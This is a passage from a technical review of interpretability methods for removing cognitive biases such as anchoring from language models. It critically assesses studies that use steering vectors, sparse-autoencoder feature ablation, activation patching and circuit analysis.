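The behavioural effects carried over well between the two sets of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But only 37.5% of interventions passed when the limit on capability loss was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. Some of the failures at one point may reflect sampling error. If steering changed 3% of answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy would extend down to about −0.9 points.

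Raj also found that the learned vectors clearly outperformed random vectors, label-shuffled vectors, and vectors matched for their effect on unrelated text. But some of the surviving interventions damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks, and some carried over poorly from multiple-choice questions to free text.

### Comparing steering with better prompts

Steering should also be compared with better prompts, which anyone can use. Valentino and colleagues found that putting four solved examples in the prompt lowered accuracy in six of their eight models and raised the content effect in six. They conclude that steering works better, but the comparison is uneven because the steering vectors drew on 2,400 labelled arguments, while the prompts used four randomly chosen examples. The researchers did not test an instruction to ignore whether the conclusion is believable.

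Huang and colleagues' debiasing instruction lowered accuracy on judgment biases overall, but its effect varied widely from bias to bias. Averaged over three models, accuracy rose by 7.7 points for the illusion of control and 6.6 for framing, but fell by 21.0 for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. The average effect of prompting is therefore weak evidence about whether a prompt would help with a particular bias.

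The instruction may not account for all of their largest gain from prompting, 40.5 points on survey questions. In their example, the prompt with the instruction also has shuffled options, while the other prompt always lists "Get better" first. A model that always answers that living standards will improve would pick the first option every time in the fixed order, even if position had no effect on its answers, so shuffling alone would make it look less biased.

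For anchoring, Kraishan found that asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced its average pull on all five test items, although the pull increased for one model, DeepSeek-V3. The overall effect was not significant, but it could hardly have been with only five items, because a two-sided sign test gives p = 0.0625 even when all five move in the same direction.

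## Removing individual features

A steering vector makes the same change to the model's activations on every prompt. With sparse autoencoders, researchers can instead look for the few features that respond to a bias trigger and remove only those. A feature that is inactive on a prompt adds nothing to the activations, so removing it has no effect on that prompt. Removing features can therefore change the triggered run more than the control run.

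### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation

An encoder first turns an activation x into a list of feature activations z. In the notation of *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026),

z = φ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix, b_enc and b_dec are constant vectors, and φ sets most entries of z to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

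x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here z_j measures how active feature j is, and d_j is its direction. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. For example, a common dictionary for Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 features per layer, while each activation has 3,584 numbers.

In the standard version, which *SteerRM* (2026) uses to explain its method, training minimises

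‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|z_j|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features. The formula does not include the model's answers, so training does not favour features that the model uses.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known components. Three explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the components, and one of these closely matched only 3. The fourth found 99.9% of the components, but only 43% in a more realistic version of the test.

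### Why the reconstruction error needs its own control

The rebuilt activation x̂ never equals x exactly. The difference, e = x − x̂, is the *reconstruction error*, and it can affect the answer. Suppose researchers replace x with a reconstruction that lacks one feature. They have then removed both the feature and the error. In these invented results for the African question, most of the apparent success comes from the error:

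| Activation passed to the next layer | Control answer | Anchored answer | Bias effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 42 | 60 | 18 |
| Full reconstruction, x̂ | 43 | 54 | 11 |
| Reconstruction without feature j, x̂ − z_j d_j | 43 | 52 | 9 |

The bias effect falls by 9 points, but removing the feature accounts for only 2 of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction rather than with the original activation.

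Alternatively, researchers can subtract the feature from the original activation, which gives x − z_j d_j. This keeps the reconstruction error in place, so only the feature changes. But the error may carry part of the bias, as it does in the table, and removing features cannot remove that part. Running the full reconstruction is still useful, because it shows how much of the bias effect depends on the error.

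### Zero, the mean, or a value from another run

Ablating a feature means choosing a replacement value for it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all the usual choices on one scale. For a bias trigger, their scale can be written as

k = (a_T − v) / (a_T − a_C)

where a_T is the feature's activation in the triggered run, a_C its activation in the control run, and v the replacement. At k = 0 nothing changes, and at k = 1 the feature has its control value. Suppose that a feature's activation is 8 when the wheel lands on 65 and 2 in the control prompt:

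| Replacement | v | k | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.33 | Does the answer depend on the feature being active at all? |
| Mean over many prompts | 4 | 0.67 | Does it depend on how this prompt differs from a typical one? |
| Value from a random prompt | 7 | 0.17 | Does it depend on what the feature encodes about this particular prompt? |
| Value from the control prompt | 2 | 1 | Does it depend on how the trigger changes the feature? |

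*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most components of a model. Zero is a more natural value for sparse features, which are inactive on most words. In this example, though, zeroing the feature lowers its activation more than removing the trigger would, and it also changes the control run.

The mean depends on which prompts go into it. If researchers compute a separate mean for each word position, only the longest prompts contribute to the means at the last positions, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that such a mean can reveal which prompt it came from. That paper proposes replacing the component with whatever constant harms the model's performance least.

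For a bias effect, replacing a feature's value with its value from the control prompt is usually most informative, because this undoes the trigger's effect on the feature and leaves the control run unchanged. But word positions in the two prompts must match, and the wheel and the comparison add words that the control prompt lacks. It is therefore easier to exchange values between prompts with the wheel on 65 and on 10.

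### Choosing features by correlation or by attribution

No one can inspect every feature, so researchers need a shortlist. Selection by *correlation* picks the features whose activation best tracks the trigger. Selection by *attribution* picks those with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Measuring that effect exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so most researchers approximate it with

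attribution_j ≈ z_j · ∂m/∂z_j

where m is a score for the answer, such as its log-probability. The derivative measures how quickly m changes with the feature, and one backward pass through the model gives it for all features at once. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the derivative at several points between zero and z_j, which helps when the relationship is curved.

Correlation may select a feature that detects roulette but has no influence on the estimate. Attribution may select a feature indicating that the question asks for a percentage, which is information the model needs with or without an anchor. To find features that matter for the bias, m should be the bias effect itself, so that a feature's influence cancels out if it is the same on both answers.

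### Demographic bias in Gemma-2-9B

In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) compared the two methods on social stereotypes. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asked for a race or gender label after each one. For names, the correct label was the race or gender usually associated with the name. Professions have no correct race or gender, so uneven labels for them suggested a stereotype. They aimed to even out the labels for professions without making the model worse at labeling names.

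Bias was measured by the divergence

KL(P‖R) = Σ P(c) · log[P(c)/R(c)]

where P(c) is the share of label c for a profession and R(c) is an equal share for every label. Shan and Mueller selected the top 100 features per layer by each method and set them to zero. The table shows the results for features selected on names.

| Features removed | Race: accuracy on names | Race: bias on professions | Gender: accuracy on names | Gender: bias on professions |
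|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Top by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Top by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| In both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |
| By attribution only | 93.1% | 0.615 | 88.1% | 0.638 |

Removing the attribution features lowered the race bias by 34% and accuracy by two points. Removing the correlation features raised the bias by 24%, so features that correlate with race do not necessarily cause the uneven labels.

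For education, where R came from US labour statistics on each profession, the ranking was reversed. Removing attribution features raised the divergence by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. Removing correlation features lowered it by 30.7%, but some answers got worse. The model had always given lawyers a doctoral degree, but now gave them only a bachelor's in 29% of cases.

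The measure for race and gender counts evenly distributed labels as unbiased, so a damaged model that labeled professions at random would look unbiased. Removing attribution features raised the perplexity of the model's lists by 30% on average, and when the model assigned races to professions after ablation, only 73.6% of its labels were valid. Both results suggest damage. Each profession appeared only eight times, so changing one label shifts a group's share of that profession's labels by 12.5 percentage points.

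The features with the highest attribution scores respond to dates, numbers, program code and technical prose. Shan and Mueller suggest that these stand in for stereotypes about competence. A simpler explanation is that they help the model produce the strict list format the prompt requires. The attribution score measured each feature's effect on the label the model was about to give, whether or not that label was stereotyped. When the model had to give the label before the word, every race ablation lowered accuracy and raised bias.

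Shan and Mueller also tested the ablations on Winogender, whose sentences require the model to identify whom a pronoun refers to. On the 240 sentences that contradict a gender stereotype, accuracy rose from 69.6% to between 78.3% and 79.6%, whichever of the four sets of features they removed. Two of those sets have no features in common. Stereotypes may be spread over many features, or removing any large set of features may raise accuracy. Ablating random features could have helped distinguish these explanations, but Shan and Mueller report no such test.

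Even a clear success with stereotypes would not carry over directly to errors of judgment such as anchoring. A stereotype links particular concepts, such as nurses and women, whereas anchoring pulls an estimate toward whatever number the prompt contains. Researchers also decide for themselves what the unbiased answer to a stereotype test should be, but they can compare an anchored estimate with both the control answer and the truth.

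Hoang and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters for ablation. They removed features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how next-word probabilities changed. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that shared some structure across contexts. Features tied to operations on the prompt, such as copying a word, mostly had effects that varied widely with the context. If anchoring relies on features of the second type, removing one could raise some estimates and lower others.

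### False-consensus hints in MedGemma-27B

In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) studied an error closer to anchoring. They gave MedGemma-27B, an open medical model from Google, 1,273 exam questions with and without a statement that most of the model's colleagues believe a particular wrong answer. In 135 cases (10.6%), the model answered correctly without the statement but chose the suggested answer with it.

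They first ablated the features at layers 27 and 28 whose activations the hint changed most. This corrected none of the 135 answers, even when they subtracted more than the features' full contribution. They then averaged the difference in activations over all 135 pairs of prompts and subtracted twice this average at a single layer. The best layer, 29, gave 21.9% corrected answers. Finally, they sorted the pairs into two clusters and used a separate vector for each:

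| Intervention | Hinted answers corrected | Correct answers kept without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the top features | 0% | not reported |
| One vector for all prompts | 21.9% | 91.2% |
| One vector per cluster | 29.2% | 73.0% |

These percentages are impossible with 135 cases, but all four figures for the vectors fit 137 cases exactly. If there were 137 cases, the single vector corrected 30 wrong answers and made 12 correct answers wrong, while the clustered vectors corrected 40 and made 37 wrong. The clustered vectors therefore fixed ten more answers than the single vector but lost 25 more correct ones. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz acknowledge that this loss would rule out clinical use.

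The vectors, layer, strength and clusters all came from the same cases used for testing, so the results may not hold for new questions. Subtracting the vector from all 1,273 prompts could also harm answers that the hint never changed, and 30 new errors among them would cancel out the single vector's corrections.

The paper reports no test with random vectors either. Such a test matters here because the model had answered every selected case correctly without the hint. Many of the cases were therefore probably close calls, and any disturbance might return some answers to the correct ones.

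Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the model routes the bias around the removed features. Their evidence is that the 100 most affected features change from layer to layer, with an overlap of only 33% between layers 26 and 27. That percentage is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists, so the two lists share about 50 features. But each layer has its own dictionary, and the same feature number in two dictionaries need not refer to the same property, so different lists are to be expected even if the model reroutes nothing.

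The failure may have other causes. The features were chosen by how much their activation changed, which is only a correlation, so the model may not use them. The dictionaries were also trained on Gemma 3, the general model that MedGemma is based on, so part of the hint's influence may lie in the reconstruction error.

### How other components can hide a feature's role

Removing a feature on its own may have no effect even if the feature matters, because a second feature may carry the same information. Attribution can miss both features, since a small change in either one may make no difference while the other is active.

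*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for this kind of backup by removing one set of components and measuring which others become more important. Testing every pair in a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 134 million comparisons, so researchers need a method that narrows the search.

Later layers can also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after researchers ablated one attention layer, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, but the compensation was incomplete and varied a lot.

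Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing takes over from a removed feature. If a feature directly raises an estimate by 10 points and a later component always offsets 6 of them, removing the feature also removes the offset, so the estimate falls by only 4 points. The later component seems to compensate for the removal, but its rule has not changed.

They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the signal for the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed this signal in steps and measured the effect of later components on the verdict. They fitted a straight line,

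E = c + γλ

where λ is 1 in the normal run and −1 when the signal has its value from the opposite statement. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ that was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that they worked against the signal. The lines also predicted the effects at intermediate steps fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. This holds only within the natural range of activations, and the researchers had selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood.

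The 4-point fall in the example is the relevant number for debiasing because it is the ablation's actual effect, but it understates the feature's direct contribution to the bias, which is 10 points. The MedGemma result does not show whether the ablated features were unused, duplicated or offset. Removing larger sets of features together, and comparing the effect with that of removing equally large random sets, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

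### Features that respond to words associated with reasoning

A feature's label can also be wrong. Researchers have reported "reasoning features" that activate more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, checked whether such features respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "let".

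Researchers took the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, including those that responded only weakly. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% had a large response.

Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote counterexamples for 248 of the features that did not respond. Some counterexamples were texts that contained no reasoning but might still activate the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay". Others were paraphrases of real reasoning that might fail to activate it. None of the 248 features passed. However, the test was very demanding, with up to ten rounds of attempts per feature, and Ma and colleagues did not run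 it on a feature whose meaning was already known. Without that positive control, it is hard to say whether any feature could pass.

They also offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour word cues. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the penalty on active features shrinks each one by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. If λ/2 = 0.5, a cue of size 3 along a single direction shrinks to 2.5. A reasoning process of the same total size, spread evenly over 100 directions, has a size of 0.3 along each, so the penalty sets them all to zero. By the same argument, a dictionary might contain a feature for the phrase "most of your colleagues believe" but none for the process of deferring to colleagues.

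A feature that responds to words may still be relevant to reasoning. Ma and colleagues amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B and describe the changes in accuracy as minimal, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The first two are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to give a readable answer. That suggests general disruption, but Ma and colleagues did not amplify random features for comparison.

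### Whether single features are necessary

The simplest features respond to a single word, which makes their expected effect easy to check. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, removed such features and measured the model's score for the corresponding word. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one dictionary, this lowered the score significantly more than removing random features of similar activation.

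Cho and colleagues call the features necessary on this basis, but the effects are often small. With one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. A fall of 0.26 multiplies the odds of the word by about 0.77, so the model can usually still produce it. The work on BERT and the bracket networks used a stronger sense of necessity, in which removing the information should make the behaviour go away.

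The results also depend on the dictionary used. With the LlamaScope dictionaries, the word's rank among the model's predictions stayed close to its original value for 96 to 98% of features, which suggests that other features carried the same information. With GemmaScope on two Gemma-2 models, the figure was 62 to 71%. The language models also differed in that comparison, but two kinds of dictionary gave different results even on the same Gemma model. Researchers who claim that one feature causes a bias should therefore repeat the test with a second dictionary.

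### Features that change giving in the Dictator Game

Larger sets of features can shift a model's choices. In the Dictator Game, a player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B that it was either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. It gave 49.1% of the money in the first case, 22.1% in the second, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

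They selected 2,048 features that consistently differed between the two prompts in nine versions of the task. Their "attribution score" measures how far the activations differ along a feature's direction, so in the terms used here it is selection by correlation. They then ran the generous prompt but gave some of the features their values from the selfish run:

| Features given their values from the selfish run | Fall in giving (points) |
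|---|---|
| 328 features more active on reasoning tasks | 10.3 |
| 327 features more active on tasks about associations and feelings | 1.0 |
| Random sample of the other selected features | 0.6 |

The first group accounted for more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts, and the reverse exchange raised giving under the selfish prompt. The random sample is a fairly strict comparison because its features also differed between the prompts, but Zhang and colleagues matched the two groups only in size. If the 328 features changed more between the two runs, exchanging them was also a larger intervention than exchanging the random sample.

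This exchange shows that the features account for much of the effect of one word, "generous" or "selfish", but not that they determine giving when the prompt contains neither word. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two labelled groups into a steering vector and applied it to neutral prompts. In the Trust Game, where a player decides how much to invest with someone who may return nothing, average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2%. With the opposite sign, it fell to 2.8%. General disruption of the model would not easily explain these shifts in opposite directions.

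The same vector hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical trick questions, so it does not simply raise or lower all numbers. But each question has a single correct answer, and the model may have been too sure of it for steering to matter. A harder test would have used estimates the model is uncertain about.

Zhang and colleagues did not try to remove a bias, since generosity is not an error, but their exchange of feature values would suit anchoring well. The prompts with the wheel on 65 and on 10 differ only in the number, so researchers could copy feature values from one run to the other and check whether the estimate follows the anchor.

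## Following a bias from the prompt to the answer

Copying values between two runs, as in the Dictator Game experiment, can also show how much of a bias passes through a given part of a model. The roulette wheel is described in a few tokens near the start of the prompt, and its number starts to influence the estimate somewhere between those tokens and the answer. *Mediation analysis* divides such an effect among the routes that carry it. A medical researcher might use it to estimate how much of a drug's benefit comes from lower blood pressure.

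### Total and indirect effects

The *total effect* of a trigger is the same as the bias effect, which is 60 − 42 = 18 in the African example. To find out how much of this passes through one component, such as an attention head, researchers run one prompt with the component's activation from the other. Suppose they get these answers:

| Prompt | Source of the component's activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
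| Control | Control run | 42 |
| Control | Triggered run | 45 |
| Triggered | Control run | 52 |
| Triggered | Triggered run | 60 |

The *indirect effect* is the part of the effect that passes through the component, and the table gives two values for it. Giving the component its control activation in the triggered run lowers the answer from 60 to 52, an effect of 8. Giving it its triggered activation in the control run raises the answer from 42 to 45, an effect of 3.

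The difference of 5 between these values is the *interaction*. It arises because the component has more influence when the rest of the model has also processed the anchor. The *direct effect*, which bypasses the component, is 52 − 42 = 10. Together the three parts make up the total:

18 = 3 (through the component alone) + 10 (around it) + 5 (interaction)

So the component carries 17% or 44% of the bias, depending on the direction of the test. For debiasing, the relevant figure is 44%, because that is how much of the bias would disappear if the anchor could not affect this component.

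### Activation patching

The standard way to get these four answers is *activation patching*:

1. Run the model on the control prompt and on the triggered prompt, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the triggered prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one from the control run. Let the later layers compute the answer as usual.
3. Do the reverse, copying the component's activation from the triggered run into the control run.

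Step 2 tests whether the component is necessary for the bias, and step 3 tests whether it is sufficient. Many studies do only one of these tests, which can be misleading. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared both on a task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name out of two. They measured how far the right name's score exceeded the wrong name's. Copying one attention head's activation from an intact prompt into a corrupted one raised this difference by 2.58, but overwriting the same head in the intact run lowered it by only 0.29. A researcher who only overwrote the head would have ranked it far too low.

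Other heads had the opposite pattern. Copying their output into the corrupted run had almost no effect, because it is useful only in combination with other heads' output, but overwriting it in the intact run harmed performance.

The two directions agree better when the prompts are similar. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most

‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · c

where δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it, and c the largest curvature of the later layers' response. Where two prompts differed by a single word, the two directions ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. Where the prompts differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. An anchoring study should therefore change only the number.

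The effects of single components also don't sum to the effect of the group. In the name task, overwriting the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as responsible lowered the score difference by 4.75, but overwriting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the 26 heads disabled, the remaining ones pushed toward the wrong name. Researchers therefore have to patch a whole group of components to learn what shielding it would do.

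### An early effect in one Llama model

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* applied patching to anchoring in 2025. The researchers first tested eleven models on 100 questions. In 60 of these, the model had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor before giving its own estimate. The other 40 included an unrelated number, such as a slot machine result. By the paper's criteria, models showed anchoring on between 22% and 60.5% of the questions, depending on the model.

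They patched only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on ten questions where it had shown the effect. They added random noise to the vectors of selected words, including the anchor, "higher", "lower" and the subject of the question. Then they restored one activation at a time to its original value and computed

D(P_original ‖ P_noised) − D(P_original ‖ P_restored)

where each P is the model's probability distribution over the next token and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A high score means that the restored activation brought the output closer to the original.

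Restoring the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had an effect only before the middle layers, and generally no more than restoring the subject of the question. Restoring the model's own answer of "higher" or "lower" had almost no effect. The paper concludes that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly in the early layers.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because restoring an activation at the anchor's position can help only if later layers still read from that position. Once attention has copied the number to the end of the prompt, the original position no longer matters, even if the number still influences the estimate through every remaining layer. The paper reports no separate score for the last position, where that influence would appear.

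The measure is also not specific to bias. The original run contained the anchor, and the researchers patched nothing from a control prompt, so a high score may reflect anything the word contributes to the answer. The divergence also has no direction, so it does not show whether the estimate moved toward the anchor. The same applies to *It's How You Ask* (2026), which patched activations between prompts that differed in gender-associated wording and found the largest changes in layers 0 to 7.

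### Measuring the competition between two answers

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, published in June 2026, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman used a proper control and a directional measure. They took 100 estimation questions from a collection of human anchoring experiments and gave each one nine answer options, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days and the anchors are 15 and 49 days.

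A sentence about a slot machine comes before the question and contains one of the anchors. The control prompt replaces the number with a string of X's of the same token length, so every word has the same position in both prompts. The models were the base and instruction-tuned (further trained to follow requests) versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They defined

m = logit(correct option) − logit(anchor option)

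where a logit is the model's raw score for an option before it turns the scores into probabilities. The change Δm is m with the anchor minus m with the control, and a negative value means that the anchor option has gained on the correct one. To check this measure against behaviour, they computed how far the anchor moved the model's average answer, as a fraction of the range of options. The table gives results for low and high anchors.

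| Model | Shift in average answer | Mean Δm | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 / +0.134 | −1.28 / −2.29 | 0.47 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.141 / +0.202 | −3.69 / −7.10 | 0.29 / 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 / +0.042 | −0.12 / −0.31 | 0.33 / 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.063 / +0.023 | −0.78 / −1.41 | 0.34 / 0.18 |

All four models moved toward the anchor in both directions. A Δm of −2.29 divides the odds of the correct option against the anchor option by about ten. The correlations, which Owusu and colleagues computed so that positive values mean agreement, range from 0.18 to 0.75. At the lower end, m is a poor predictor of which questions an anchor affects most.

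One reason may be that m covers only two of the nine options. If an anchor of 49 moves the model from 27 to 35, m can stay the same. m can also fall when the estimate is not biased, because the model may favour the anchor option for repeating a number that has just appeared in the prompt. A test with anchors that are not among the options would help to distinguish copying from a biased estimate.

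The multiple-choice format matters too. The instruction-tuned Qwen moved toward both anchors on 66% of the questions when given nine options, but on only 2% when given two.

### How much a small circuit recovers

Owusu and colleagues then searched for the parts of each model that carry the anchor's influence on m. They treated the model as a network whose nodes are components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and whose edges are the pathways from one component to another. They ranked the nodes and edges by their attribution scores for m, and the top-ranked fraction forms a *circuit*.

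To test a circuit C, they ran the control prompt, left C alone, and overwrote everything else with activations from the anchored run. The *faithfulness* of the circuit is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m(C) is the result of this mixed run, m(N) the value for the full control run, and m(∅) the value when nothing keeps its control activation. Suppose that m is 2.0 with the control prompt and 0 with the anchor. If a circuit of 5% of the pathways gives 1.8, its faithfulness is 0.9. Keeping the anchor's influence out of those pathways would be enough to undo 90% of its effect on m.

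The recovery score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, from 0 to 100% of the network. The table again shows low and high anchors. "Averaged" marks rankings that used integrated gradients.

| What the circuit consists of | Qwen | Qwen, tuned | Llama | Llama, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 0.36 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.46 |
| Components, averaged | 0.71 / 0.66 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
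| Pathways | 0.94 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.91 |
| Pathways, averaged | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Random pathways | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

The random scores overstate how much the random circuits recover. The two largest circuits tested contain 50% and 100% of the network, so a set that recovers nothing at 50% still scores 0.25, the area of the triangle between those two points. Some of the component circuits score not far above 0.25.

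Pathways accounted for the bias better than components in every comparison. A component sends its output to many later ones, and perhaps only a few of these connections carry the anchor's influence. If so, keeping or replacing the whole component also affects many connections that don't. This makes it unlikely that a few "anchoring heads" explain the bias. But 5% of the components and 5% of the pathways are different amounts of the model, so part of the gap may come from pathways being smaller units.

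Even similar tasks can differ in how many components carry an effect. Shih and colleagues studied a model that keeps track of a changing state under two sets of algebraic rules. Under one set, cutting a single attention link removed 94% of the effect they were tracing. Under the other, no single component accounted for more than 24% of the effect, and a route of four links accounted for 69%.

The location of the anchoring pathways depended on the model family. In both Llama models they started mostly in early layers and became rare after the middle, while in the Qwen models they were concentrated in middle and late layers. The earlier finding of a shallow effect came from one of these Llama models, so it may apply only to Llama models.

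### Low anchors, high anchors and further training

A circuit found with low anchors also works for high ones. The two circuits at 5% share about two thirds of their pathways, and swapping them gives recovery scores between 0.93 and 0.98. Some of this agreement is expected because both tests use the same questions, slot-machine sentence and correct option in m. Still, it suggests that a model does not need separate corrections for high and low anchors.

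The recovery score hides a good deal of variation in small circuits, however. These are the faithfulness values with only 5% of the pathways:

| Model and anchor tested | Its own circuit | Circuit from the opposite anchor | Circuit from the other version of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Qwen tuned, low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Llama, low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
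| Llama tuned, low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen tuned, high | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama, high | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama tuned, high | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Random circuits of this size have a faithfulness of about zero, so all of these circuits carry some of the anchor's influence. But a circuit found in the base version of a model can lose most of its effect in the tuned version, and vice versa. Anyone who finds anchoring pathways in a model would have to look for them again after further training.

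A value of 1.74 means that m overshoots the control value by 74% of the gap. This replaces the anchor's distortion with a new one, so it is no better than a value of 1. The recovery score caps such values at 1, so an overshoot scores the same as a perfect result. For the tuned Llama with low anchors, the circuit from high anchors did twice as well as the model's own, which suggests that the ranking is unreliable at this size.

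### From pathways to an intervention

Patching gives much more direct evidence about the cause of a bias than a steering vector does. It changes exactly the difference between the runs, whereas a fixed vector leaves that difference unchanged at the steered layer. The faithfulness test then shows that a small set of pathways accounts for most of the difference in m between the runs.

The test does not yet provide a way to remove anchoring, because it takes the circuit's activations from the control run, and someone who has a control prompt can use the model's answer to that prompt instead. A practical method would need either replacement activations that don't require a control prompt, such as averages over many prompts, or a permanent change to the weights, and Owusu and colleagues tried neither.

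They also did not test whether intervening on the pathways changes ordinary answers, in which the model writes out a number, or measure the side effects. The same pathways may carry any number from the prompt to the answer, including numbers the model needs. If a user gives the price of one ticket and asks for the price of six, a model that ignores the number in the prompt is worse than one that anchors. An intervention would have to leave answers to such questions intact.

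### Finding a location does not settle where to intervene

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best place to change a behaviour is the place where patching locates it. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, such as the country Paris is in, and used patching to measure how much each layer contributed to recalling each fact. They then rewrote each fact by editing the weights of a single layer, and checked whether edits worked better in the layers with the largest measured contributions.

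The patching results did not predict editing success. At layer 6, the usual choice for such edits, the correlation between them was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, while the patching result explained 1.6%.

The first of these figures is less impressive than it sounds. Edits succeeded over 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance between layers must come from edits failing at the last one, and patching has little variation to predict at the others. The result does show that an edit can succeed far from where the model normally retrieves the fact, presumably because it only has to override the fact at some point before the model produces its answer.

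Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same for truthfulness. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Ordinary steering at these heads made answers more truthful than steering at random heads. But when they trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as retraining the whole model. These results show that a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited place normally produces the behaviour. They are not evidence against causal localisation itself, because the heads were chosen with probes rather than patching.

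More recent results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In one model, the layers that patching identified were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other model, the correlation was 0.33 because editing worked well over a much wider range of layers.

Localisation may still be worthwhile if it makes an edit smaller. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) corrected failures of AI agents by retraining either a wide set of weights or only those in layers identified by a causal test. In a Qwen model, the local version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It scored slightly worse on the main measure of remaining failures (0.225 against 0.205), but it damaged the model's other abilities less. Conditional steering did worse than either, at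 0.385. Two rules meant to predict where local editing would succeed failed on other model families.

The pathways found by patching are good candidates for an intervention against anchoring, but researchers need to compare intervening there with intervening elsewhere in the model. The comparison is fair only if they optimise the intervention equally well at each place.

### When the model writes out its reasoning first

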